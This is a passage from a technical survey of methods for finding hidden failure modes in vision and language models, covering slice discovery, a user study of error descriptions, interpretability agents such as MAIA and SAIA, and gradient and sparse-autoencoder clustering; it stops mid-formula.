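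All four methods had trouble with slices defined by whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. The kind of property that defined a slice mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own activations, than for Domino and Barlow, which rely on a second network.

Merging accounts for many of the misses. Of the pictures in slices that PlaneSpot failed to find, 57% were in groups that combined several planted slices, like group 4 in the example. For Domino, the figure was 36%. To check whether the activations had failed to separate the slices, the researchers looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten classifiers where it merged the most. In eight of them, a person could easily see the slices as separate patches, so the clustering had joined slices that were separate on the map. This is a reason to show people the map as well as the finished groups.

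The hardest problem for a user is choosing the settings. Spotlight requires each region to cover a minimum share of the data. Its discovery rate on 20 practice classifiers was 0.88 with a minimum of 1% or 2%, but below 0.5 with a minimum of 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings found different sets of slices because they differed in how well they handled narrow ones, so there may be no single right setting for a model with several weaknesses. PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.95 with the best weight for the classifier's confidence and 0.57 without it.

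The researchers could choose good settings because they knew the planted slices in the practice classifiers, but someone with an ordinary model has no known slices to check settings against. Konforti and colleagues describe the same difficulty in choosing the number of groups, and suggest increasing it until their method's own measure of fit stops improving.

### What fifteen people concluded

All these scores compare groups of images with planted slices. But a developer has to describe the problem before acting on it, for instance by collecting more photographs of stop signs in snow, and the description may be wrong. Plumb and colleagues proposed a way to test descriptions without planted flaws. A person describes each group, and the researchers collect new images that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

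Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran such a test in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network on COCO without planting any errors, and looked at its failures to detect aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. They also made four groups by drawing misclassified images at random, to imitate a developer who simply looks through some errors.

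The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience with machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which group came from which source. For each group, they saw up to 20 images with the errors outlined in red, wrote one description that fitted as many images as possible, and marked the images it matched. Three people described each of the 60 groups, giving 180 descriptions in total.

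To check a description such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of giraffes by how well they fitted it. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They dropped the 44 descriptions with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136. They called a description correct if the network was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on the matching images than on typical images of the object.

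By this standard, 35% of the descriptions based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

The percentages depend on how the researchers picked the comparison images, because CLIP favours clear, typical views. For example, the network recognised 88% of the broccoli in the images that CLIP ranked highest, but only 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis twice, each time comparing the matching images with all the images of the object. In one of these repeats, they also changed how they chose the matching images, picking those that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone.

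| Source of the group | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with all images | Correct, compared with all images, different selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order stays the same and Domino's lead over random errors remains significant, so grouping errors with Domino probably helps people. It is much less certain how often it leads them to the right conclusion, with estimates ranging from about half the time to nine times in ten. CLIP may also have biased the comparison, because Domino used it to form the groups and the researchers used it to find the images for the check. The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, because they treated the descriptions as independent even though each person wrote 12 and three people described the same group.

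PlaneSpot found more of the planted slices on COCO, but people drew more correct conclusions from Domino's groups. The difference between the two methods was significant in only one of the three analyses. Still, how many planted slices a method finds may not predict how much it helps people with natural ones.

These early measurements all come from one university and one type of network, and later evaluations have mostly measured other things. Konforti and colleagues compared Domino with newer methods on known slices, but they didn't include PlaneSpot or ask people to write descriptions. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but nobody checked whether the conclusions they drew from it were true.

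### Coherent groups and wrong conclusions

Developers of slice discovery methods had often judged a group by whether its images had something in common. Both methods in the study, Domino and PlaneSpot, did well by this measure. Participants matched about 13 of the 20 images in a group to their own description, compared with about 9 for random errors, and found the methods' groups easier to describe.

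Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the number of matching images and whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups.

The earlier example of a classifier that is right on 90% of zebras with people shows how this can happen. A participant who sees only the failures, all outlined in red, will write "zebras with people". That description fits every image shown, but it is wrong as an account of where the classifier fails, because the classifier gets most zebras with people right.

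The methods encourage this by design. Domino gives extra weight to the classifier's prediction, and PlaneSpot adds the classifier's confidence, so both tend to separate failures from successes that look much the same. SpotCheck can't reveal the drawback of leaving out those successes, because the classifier fails on almost every picture in a planted slice and there are hardly any successes to leave out. A setting that does well on SpotCheck could therefore give misleading results on an ordinary model.

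People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. The count was lenient, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two judges thought so. The instructions may have added to the disagreement by asking for a single description of each group. In an early trial without that instruction, people often combined two ideas, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal".

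A description can be partly right and still point to the wrong cause. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier used anglers' hands to recognise tench, a fish that people often hold in photographs. This suggests that the classifier should do badly on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues looked at the classifier's activations and suspected that it instead did badly on tench under water. They collected 120 new photographs from Google, 40 each of tench held by people, in nets and under water. The classifier recognised all 40 of the tench held by people, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those under water. The result for nets counts against the idea that the classifier does badly whenever people are absent. The evidence that it does badly under water is weaker, because it rests on a difference of four photographs.

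Computer-written descriptions have the same problem. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested descriptions of Domino's groups for six kinds of object, such as brooms and lemons. Of the descriptions written by one program, 62% were nonsensical or did not mention the object; for another program, the figure was 33%. The researchers discarded these and used the rest to find new photographs on the internet. A large, accurate classifier failed on 7–9% of these photographs, compared with 11% of ordinary ImageNet test images. The description "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" was clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it. *PRIME* (2023) also found that descriptions written after clustering sometimes fit the failures badly. PRIME and HiBug2 both start from readable tags instead.

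### Testing a description on fresh data

Johnson and colleagues recommend treating every description as a hypothesis and testing it on further images, including ones that the model gets right. Several participants had asked for this. One wanted to retrieve other images while writing, to see how good the description was. The researchers also suggest that tools look for counterexamples. Most tools retrieve the images most similar to those that prompted the description, which makes it easy to confirm a mistaken idea.

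*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* had already built testing into the search with a system called AdaVision. A person types a topic such as "stop sign in snow", looks at matching photographs from the internet, and marks where the model fails. The system uses these marks to find more photographs on which the model is likely to fail, and a language model suggests further topics. The person can then narrow or drop the topic. The large classifier failed on 28% of new photographs that fitted the topics people settled on, compared with 7–9% of those that fitted Domino's descriptions.

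The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because people had searched the same internet collection that supplied the test photographs. But the classifier also failed on 23% of photographs of these topics from a Google image search, so the problem was not limited to that collection.

Checking more images is not a fair test if the user chooses them by their errors. In a trial of VISLIX by Yan and colleagues, an expert searched for cars in snowy weather and moved a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The detector found three of the group's 11 cars, a recall of 27%, but a different slider position could have given a very different figure. *GH-ESD* avoids a single cut-off by scoring how strongly each object fits a description. It accepts the description only if errors become steadily more common as the fit improves.

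The most thorough test would use every matching item in a dataset, which requires labelling the whole dataset. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this for text, a technique called semantic slicing. A developer might suspect, for example, that a program for detecting abusive comments does badly on comments about Muslims. A keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss a comment that refers only to people with ties to Saudi Arabia. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, turns the developer's phrase into a yes-or-no question, adds a few worked examples, and asks a language model that question about every comment. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the setup, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

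Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets where the correct labels were already available. The model under test did significantly worse on seven of the slices than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's labels were far from perfect, but they identified all seven, with one false alarm, on comments about gay people. The model was 71% accurate on the true slice, which was about average, but only 64% accurate on the comments SemSlicer had selected. Errors in selecting test data can therefore make a model look weaker on a slice than it is.

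Semantic slicing selects texts that match the developer's description, which may not capture what the developer meant. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". After seeing them, the researcher realised that the interesting cases involved an imbalance of power between men and women, and asked for power imbalance instead. Such revisions are useful, but each one is a new hypothesis. A developer who keeps rewording a description until the model scores badly on it may end up with a chance result, so the final wording needs a test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

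## MAIA and SAIA: agents that run experiments on vision models

Most of the methods described so far sort existing data. A person must then guess what the items in a group have in common and collect new images to test the guess. An interpretability agent does both itself, choosing each new input based on earlier results.

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced an early example, the Automated Interpretability Agent, and tested it on functions whose rules they knew. One function scored words from 0 to 1, with high scores for words related to road transport. The agent, which ran on GPT-4, had to work out this rule by testing words. It first tried six everyday words. "Car" scored 0.98, and the others, such as "cat" and "house", scored almost nothing. In the next batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" 0.001, so the agent tried more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98,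 "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing. After a last check with words such as "motorcycle" (0.95) and "helicopter" (0.001), the agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right but a little too broad, since it also covers trains.

The FIND benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions of this general kind, including ones that do arithmetic, manipulate strings of letters, or return facts such as the capital of a country. The best agent failed to describe 48% of them adequately, and two of its weaknesses matter for finding unexpected strategies.

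One weakness is that the agents searched narrowly, tending to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". If a function responds only to arachnids or to *The New York Times*, all of these score near zero and give the agent nothing to follow up. On functions that respond to a concept, the GPT-4 agent's success rate was 56% when it started from nothing and 89% when the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them related to the concept. But GPT-4 also reached 89% using only those ten words and their scores, so experiments added nothing to the starting examples for these functions. Experiments did help with functions based on facts, where the success rate was 74% with starting examples alone and 92% with both.

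The other weakness is that the agents can miss exceptions. Some functions follow a simple rule for almost all inputs but break it for one group, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. An agent that tries Japan, France and Kenya will conclude that the function returns the capital. A model with a Clever Hans strategy can also look normal on most inputs.

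### One run with images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, extended the idea to vision models. Their agent, MAIA, runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short programs that call a set of tools:

- One tool retrieves the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that score highest on the subject model.
- Another generates new images from a written description.
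- An editing tool changes one thing in an image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse.
- For a less biased view of the results, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe the images.
- A log keeps results for later steps.

Suppose a user asks what a vase detector relies on, and the detector gives higher scores to vases with flowers in them. The agent first retrieves the 15 highest-scoring images. Nearly all show flowers, but most also show a vase on a table indoors, so the agent lists both flowers and indoor settings as hypotheses. It then generates an empty vase on a table, which scores 0.3, and a vase of roses in a field, which scores 0.9. These scores count against the indoor setting. The agent then replaces the roses in the second image with bare branches, and the score drops to 0.4. It now hypothesizes that the detector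 relies specifically on flowers, rather than on anything that stands in a vase.

The retrieved images address the narrow search that limited the earlier agent, because they immediately show what the subject model responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA did best when it could use both real and generated images.

### What MAIA could do

MAIA's main test was describing what single neurons respond to. The researchers compared it with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three networks. MILAN is an earlier program that describes a neuron from the images that activate it most, without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA.

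To score the descriptions, GPT-4 turned them into prompts for new images, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the prompts that best matched each description. If a description is good, the images generated from its chosen prompts should activate the neuron strongly. The table shows the average activation on those images. The scales differ between networks, so values can be compared only within a row.

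| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks and about as well as the experts on two. Its advantage over MILAN came mostly from the deeper layers, where neurons respond to more complex things. However, the test can't reveal what MAIA, MILAN and the experts all missed, because all the test images came from their descriptions. For example, if a neuron also responds to watermarks but no description mentions them, the test images won't include any watermarks.

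The researchers therefore also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to the label. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time.

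MAIA also helped make a classifier more robust to changes in background. The researchers trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. When the backgrounds changed, its accuracy was 73.1%. They took the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and had MAIA judge whether each one responded to a single breed in every setting. MAIA kept 22, and a new classifier using only those neurons reached 83.7%. Choosing 22 of the 50 at random gave 70.5%, and choosing 22 by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain the gain.

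This is good evidence that MAIA can test for a cue, but weaker evidence that it can discover one. Its instructions did not specify which breed went with which background, but they listed the five backgrounds and directed MAIA to reject any neuron that depended on something other than the dog.

The experiment closest to an open search looked for biases in an ImageNet classifier. The researchers gave MAIA the name of a class and told it to find settings in which the classifier gave that class a lower probability. MAIA reported biases for some classes but none for others, such as "flagpole". The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and the results as broad failure categories. They had no list of the classifier's true biases, so they could not calculate a discovery rate.

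The researchers also warn that MAIA needs human supervision, because it sometimes draws conclusions from very few images and is prone to confirmation bias. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the retrieved images, then stopped and gave a description specific to that scene. Its instructions may have encouraged this, since they said to update hypotheses only when an image scored higher than earlier ones, which favours extreme examples over patterns. The researchers add that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

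### SAIA checks its own conclusions

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues tried to correct the tendency to stop too early. Their agent, SAIA, comes from the same laboratory as MAIA, uses similar tools and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA adds an important test that every conclusion has to pass.

After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of ten images. Both sets show the object, but only one has the attribute that SAIA believes the subject model relies on. An image generator makes the images and the subject model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets differ enough, the run ends. Otherwise SAIA receives the images and scores, looks for what its conclusion doesn't explain, and starts another round of experiments.

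In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. The test showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting was educational, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. A run can last up to ten rounds, but most end after two to four.

The test resembles the check on new images, including counterexamples, that Johnson and colleagues recommended for descriptions written by people.

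### A benchmark of 130 models

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted flaws. Each combines an existing network that detects an object, such as a bird, with another that checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. The model returns the full detection score when both are present and a lower score when the object appears without the attribute. The reduction is large in the strong version of the benchmark and smaller in the weak version.

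The 18 kinds of attribute include the object's colour, material, setting and state (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of the person with it. Some models reverse a common association. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on women, and its counterpart responds more strongly to aprons on men. These counterintuitive models test whether an agent can find unexpected behaviour.

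The main measure is the *predictiveness score*. A language model uses a description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 images that were predicted correctly. If nine of the ten "high" images score high and seven of the ten "low" images score low, the predictiveness score is 16/20, or 0.8. Guessing would give about 0.5.

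SAIA's predictiveness rose from round to round and ended higher than that of every method it was compared with. These included a method that only describes the highest-scoring images, and an agent like MAIA that had SAIA's tools and language model but not its self-check. The researchers also ran ten such agents and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts.

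However, the predictiveness score is very similar to the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. An agent that revises its answer until it passes a test will tend to do well on a similar one. A description can also predict the model's scores without naming the true cue. If a tie detector gives higher scores to ties worn by men, and the image generator mostly draws men in offices, "ties in offices" will predict the detector's scores fairly well.

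A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the descriptions with the planted attribute. GPT-4 was given two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a rival, and chose the one closer to the true description. In the strong version of the benchmark, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival. Equally good descriptions would each be chosen 50% of the time, so the improvement is real but modest. Neither measure gives a discovery rate, because the closer of two descriptions can still be wrong.

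### Models with two cues

A small additional experiment does let us calculate a discovery rate. Li and colleagues built ten models, each with two planted cues. Five gave a full score only when both cues were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five gave one when either cue was present, as with a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach. The table shows for how many models each agent found neither, one or both cues.

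| Full score requires | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both cues | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either cue | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either cue | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the "and" models, which required both cues, SAIA found nine of the ten individual cues and the MAIA-style agent found four. When either cue was enough, SAIA found three of ten and the MAIA-style agent found two. The self-check clearly helped in the "and" models. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", the test will include wooden benches in parks and streets, which score low, so SAIA will have to look for the missing cue.

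In an "or" model, a conclusion that names only one cue can pass the test. Wooden benches score high, and metal benches mostly score low unless they are on a beach. Li and colleagues think SAIA did badly on these models because it stops once it has found one cue. A successful run ends with one good explanation, and nothing in the procedure makes the agent check for another, which can lower recall.

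Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though, because SAIA found neither cue in three of the five "or" models. For the bench detector, SAIA concluded "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something that tends to appear with the cue.

Changing one thing at a time is also less informative here. Suppose the agent starts from a high-scoring picture of a wooden bench on a beach, and either the wood or the beach is enough to keep the score high. The score then stays high whether the agent changes the wood to metal or moves the wooden bench to a street, so both cues look irrelevant.

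Ten models are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the "or" result is worrying because ordinary classifiers often respond to any one of several features. For example, an agent that found the horse classifier's reliance on hurdles might stop before finding its reliance on the copyright tag.

### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with nothing planted in them. They used CLIP to score how well images matched phrases such as "A picture of a scientist", and SAIA found that CLIP gave higher scores to scientists in traditional laboratories and to teachers in classrooms. The other model was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for self-driving cars. It detected pedestrians more confidently when there was a crosswalk, and cyclists more confidently from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

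SAIA had relied largely on generated images to reach these conclusions, so the researchers checked them on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and object | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
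| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction. On real photographs, the differences for YOLOv8 are much larger than on generated ones, while those for CLIP are smaller, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears. But the researchers selected the real photographs and did not edit them, so the two sets may differ in other ways. People on a crosswalk are often close to the camera and in full view, while people elsewhere may be far away or half hidden behind parked cars. To isolate the effect of the crosswalk, the researchers would have to remove it from the same photographs.

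Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the model to judge whether these findings are flaws. CLIP's reliance on a classroom to recognise teachers may be reasonable, since few teachers can be identified as teachers without one. But a car that overlooks people who cross the road outside marked crossings is dangerous.

### Can an agent find what nobody expects?

Both agents need to be told where to look. A user gives SAIA one subject model and one object, and SAIA sees only the highest-scoring images for that object and the images it creates. It never surveys the whole dataset, so it could easily miss a strategy that affects 2% of the images and doesn't produce the very highest scores.

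The language model generates the hypotheses, and its instructions steer them. SAIA's instructions list several types of bias to consider, such as settings, demographics, and lighting or camera angle. They also give two examples of good answers, that a dog classifier prefers white dogs and that a surfboard classifier prefers beaches. White objects and beach settings are both among the attributes planted in the benchmark. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well an agent identifies a familiar type of cue.

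SAIA's predictiveness was lower on the counterintuitive models, where the cue is less familiar, although it still improved from round to round. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that the language model's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers and lead to confirmation bias.

The image generator is also biased. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If a tie detector responds more strongly to men and every generated picture shows a man, the agent has no pictures of women for comparison. The researchers tested this by controlling how often the generator drew men or women for such a detector. SAIA found the detector's bias at every ratio, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

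An agent like SAIA probably would not have found the strategies that SpRAy revealed. The horse tag might appear in several of the highest-scoring photographs, but the agent would have to choose to test a small line of text, and the image generator would have to reproduce it. The aeroplane border would be even harder to find, because generated images that are already square need no padding. SAIA's benchmark includes no cues like these, only ones that a language model can easily suggest and an image generator can usually draw.

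However, agents have an advantage over methods that only sort existing data. A cluster of heatmaps or errors shows that an attribute accompanies some behaviour of the model. An agent can change the attribute and see whether the behaviour changes, which is direct evidence of cause. The SpRAy team had to design this follow-up test by hand for the horse tag.

An agent can also separate things that always occur together in the data, which is the hardest case for the other methods. Even if every horse photograph in a collection carried the tag, generated horses would lack it and all score low, which should at least give the agent a reason to investigate.

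The causal evidence is reliable only if the images match what the agent requested. MAIA's editing tool often failed at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and a failed edit can mislead the agent. When researchers sabotaged half of SAIA's image requests so that the generator drew something unrelated, SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the sabotaged trials.

### Cost and newer systems

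A ten-round SAIA run cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at three 15-minute rounds per class, would take about a month on one card, and each run would probably report a single cue. This would cost at most about $3,000, so time is the greater obstacle, though a developer with more graphics cards could reduce it.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop to describe neurons. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a list of concepts, each scored by how strongly it activates the neuron. The model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is added to the list as the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones.

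For one neuron, the loop started with the concept "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" activated the neuron more strongly. On one standard network, LINE's descriptions separated images of the named concept from other images with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best of three older methods. That comparison did not include MAIA or SAIA. LINE searches for whatever activates a neuron most, so it could overlook a weaker cue, but it keeps the full list of concepts and their scores for a person to inspect.

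More freedom to experiment doesn't always help. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that an agent explaining components of language models did no better overall than a single pass over a fixed set of results. The agent's answers also varied considerably from run to run, so a run is worth repeating before relying on its result.

An agent may be most useful after another method has narrowed the search. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with thousands of concepts that a sparse autoencoder has extracted from a network, and select the few dozen that a particular task needs. They argue that using an agent like MAIA to name thousands of concepts would cost too much, but naming a few dozen would not. They still want a person to check the names, partly because an agent can name a concept correctly without noticing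 that the classifier has no good reason to use it.

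## Grouping language-model behaviour by internal computation

Most of the subject models described so far classify images. SpRAy can cluster their heatmaps because it divides every map into the same 20 × 20 grid, so each cell covers the same part of every picture, but texts have no equivalent grid.

A language model reads a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An attribution map for that prediction has a score for every earlier token. Maps from different texts are hard to compare position by position because they usually differ in length. Even when they don't, the seventh token of one text need not correspond to the seventh token of another, and a misleading cue such as the word "never" could be anywhere. It is also unclear what to group, because an answer of 200 tokens involves 200 predictions, each with its own map.

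Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by describing each prediction in terms of parts of the model, which are the same for every text. The first attempts used the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Clustering predictions by their gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to break a language model's behaviour into separate skills. They were testing a theory of why larger models do better, not auditing a model, but their method closely resembles SpRAy.

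They compared predictions by their gradients. The gradient of a prediction has one entry for each parameter, which measures how much a slight change in that parameter would change the model's error. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should have large entries for the same parameters. All gradients from one model have the same number of entries, however long the texts are.

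The similarity of two gradients depends on the angle θ between them:

similarity = 1 − θ/180°

Suppose a network has three parameters, and two predictions have the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0). The cosine of the angle between the gradients is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the angle is about 16° and the similarity is 0.91. A third prediction has the gradient (0, 0, 5), which is at a right angle to both, so its similarity to each is 0.5.

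Michaud and colleagues tried this on the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has about 19 million parameters, not counting those that handle the vocabulary. They picked 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, excluding many that it could have copied from earlier in the same text. They sorted the predictions into 400 groups with spectral clustering, the technique SpRAy uses.

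In most groups, the model predicted the same token every time, usually for a recognisable reason. One group contained predictions of different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one group contained predictions of commas after opening phrases such as "One day", and another contained predictions of nouns that had already appeared in the story.

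Because the method groups correct predictions, it could in principle reveal a Clever Hans strategy that never causes an error. But Michaud and colleagues did not change anything inside the model to check that the members of a group share a mechanism. They tested the method on a small network that had learned 500 artificial subtasks. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than inputs from different ones. The resulting group sizes only roughly matched the true sizes, and the test didn't yield a discovery rate.

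Computing the similarities took a few hours on one A100 data-centre graphics card. The method is harder to apply to larger models, because 10,000 gradients from a model with 8 billion parameters contain 80 trillion numbers. The researchers called the method neither very principled nor scalable. It also assigns each prediction to a single group, although they thought most predictions probably draw on several skills.

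### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are much shorter than gradients, but they are hard to read, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. As in the earlier search of CLIP, a *sparse autoencoder* can rewrite them as a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. The autoencoder approximates the activation *x* by adding up a few of these directions:

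x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, fᵢ is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero.

Suppose a model's activation at some token is (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), the constant is zero, and the dictionary has six features. One responds to legal language and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another responds to dates and has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder gives the first an activity of 5, the second an activity of 2, and the other four an activity of 0:

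5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5.2, 1.6)

This is off by only 0.1 in two places. Three obscure numbers have become "legal language, 5; dates, 2".

The autoencoder learns features by training to reconstruct a large number of activations accurately while keeping the total activity of the features low. No one chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

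Features also make it possible to compare activity at different positions in a text. A legal-language feature means the same thing at the third token as at the ninetieth, so a program can add up its activity over a whole text. Each text then becomes a list with one entry per feature, but the list doesn't record where in the text each feature was active. The features in this section come from the subject model's own activations, rather than from a separate reader model run on the subject model's texts.

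### From clusters to circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined gradient clustering with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They clustered the same small Pythia model's predictions by gradients, activations or both, then worked out which features each cluster depended on.

The direct way to measure a feature's importance is to set its activity to zero, run the model again, and see how much less likely the right token becomes. This takes too long for a large dictionary, so the researchers estimated the effect. If a feature has an activity of 5, and each extra unit would raise the log-probability of the right token by 0.2, then removing the feature should lower the log-probability by about 1. A single calculation can estimate this effect for all the features. Marks and colleagues used a slower but more accurate version that averages over ten levels of activity. They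 summed the effects over all positions in a text and averaged them over the cluster. The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, make up the cluster's *circuit*.

The circuits showed that what looked like one strategy could be several, which someone naming the clusters from their members alone would have missed. In a cluster about continuing sequences, the model used both general features for "the next one in order" and narrow features that recognised specific patterns, such as an "A3" earlier in the text followed by a new "A", where a 4 should come next. In a cluster of predictions of the word "to", one feature responded to words that can take an infinitive, and another responded to the objects of verbs or prepositions.

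The pipeline produced thousands of clusters with circuits, most of them unlabelled. The researchers called evaluating them an open problem and did not measure recall.

Their best evidence from intervention comes from a separate experiment on a classifier, which they trained on the Pythia model's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so gender always matched profession and a search for errors would find nothing. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. After looking at what each one responded to, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

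| Classifier | Matches the profession | Matches the gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, so the labels were a good guide to what the features did. The test was not blind, since the researchers had chosen gender as the cue. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue beforehand, only to recognise it among 67 labels. The researchers could not do the same with individual neurons, because hardly any were interpretable.

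The most demanding step is training the autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues say takes a lot of compute but is needed only once per model. Their autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations. If a strategy depends on the missing part, no feature will reveal it.

Both studies are mainly of historical interest, because their models were tiny even then. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to models with billions of parameters, often using dictionaries that others had already trained.

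### Grouping many answers to one question

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, avoid the problem of lining up positions in another way. They sample hundreds of answers to one question and group them. The answers can differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. They all follow the same prompt, so every position in the prompt lines up.

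Two lists of numbers describe each answer. The first is an embedding of the answer's meaning, produced by a separate model. The second is an attribution signature, which records how much each feature at each position in the prompt contributed, on average, to the answer's tokens. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

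The grouping minimises

H + β × [γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_attribution]

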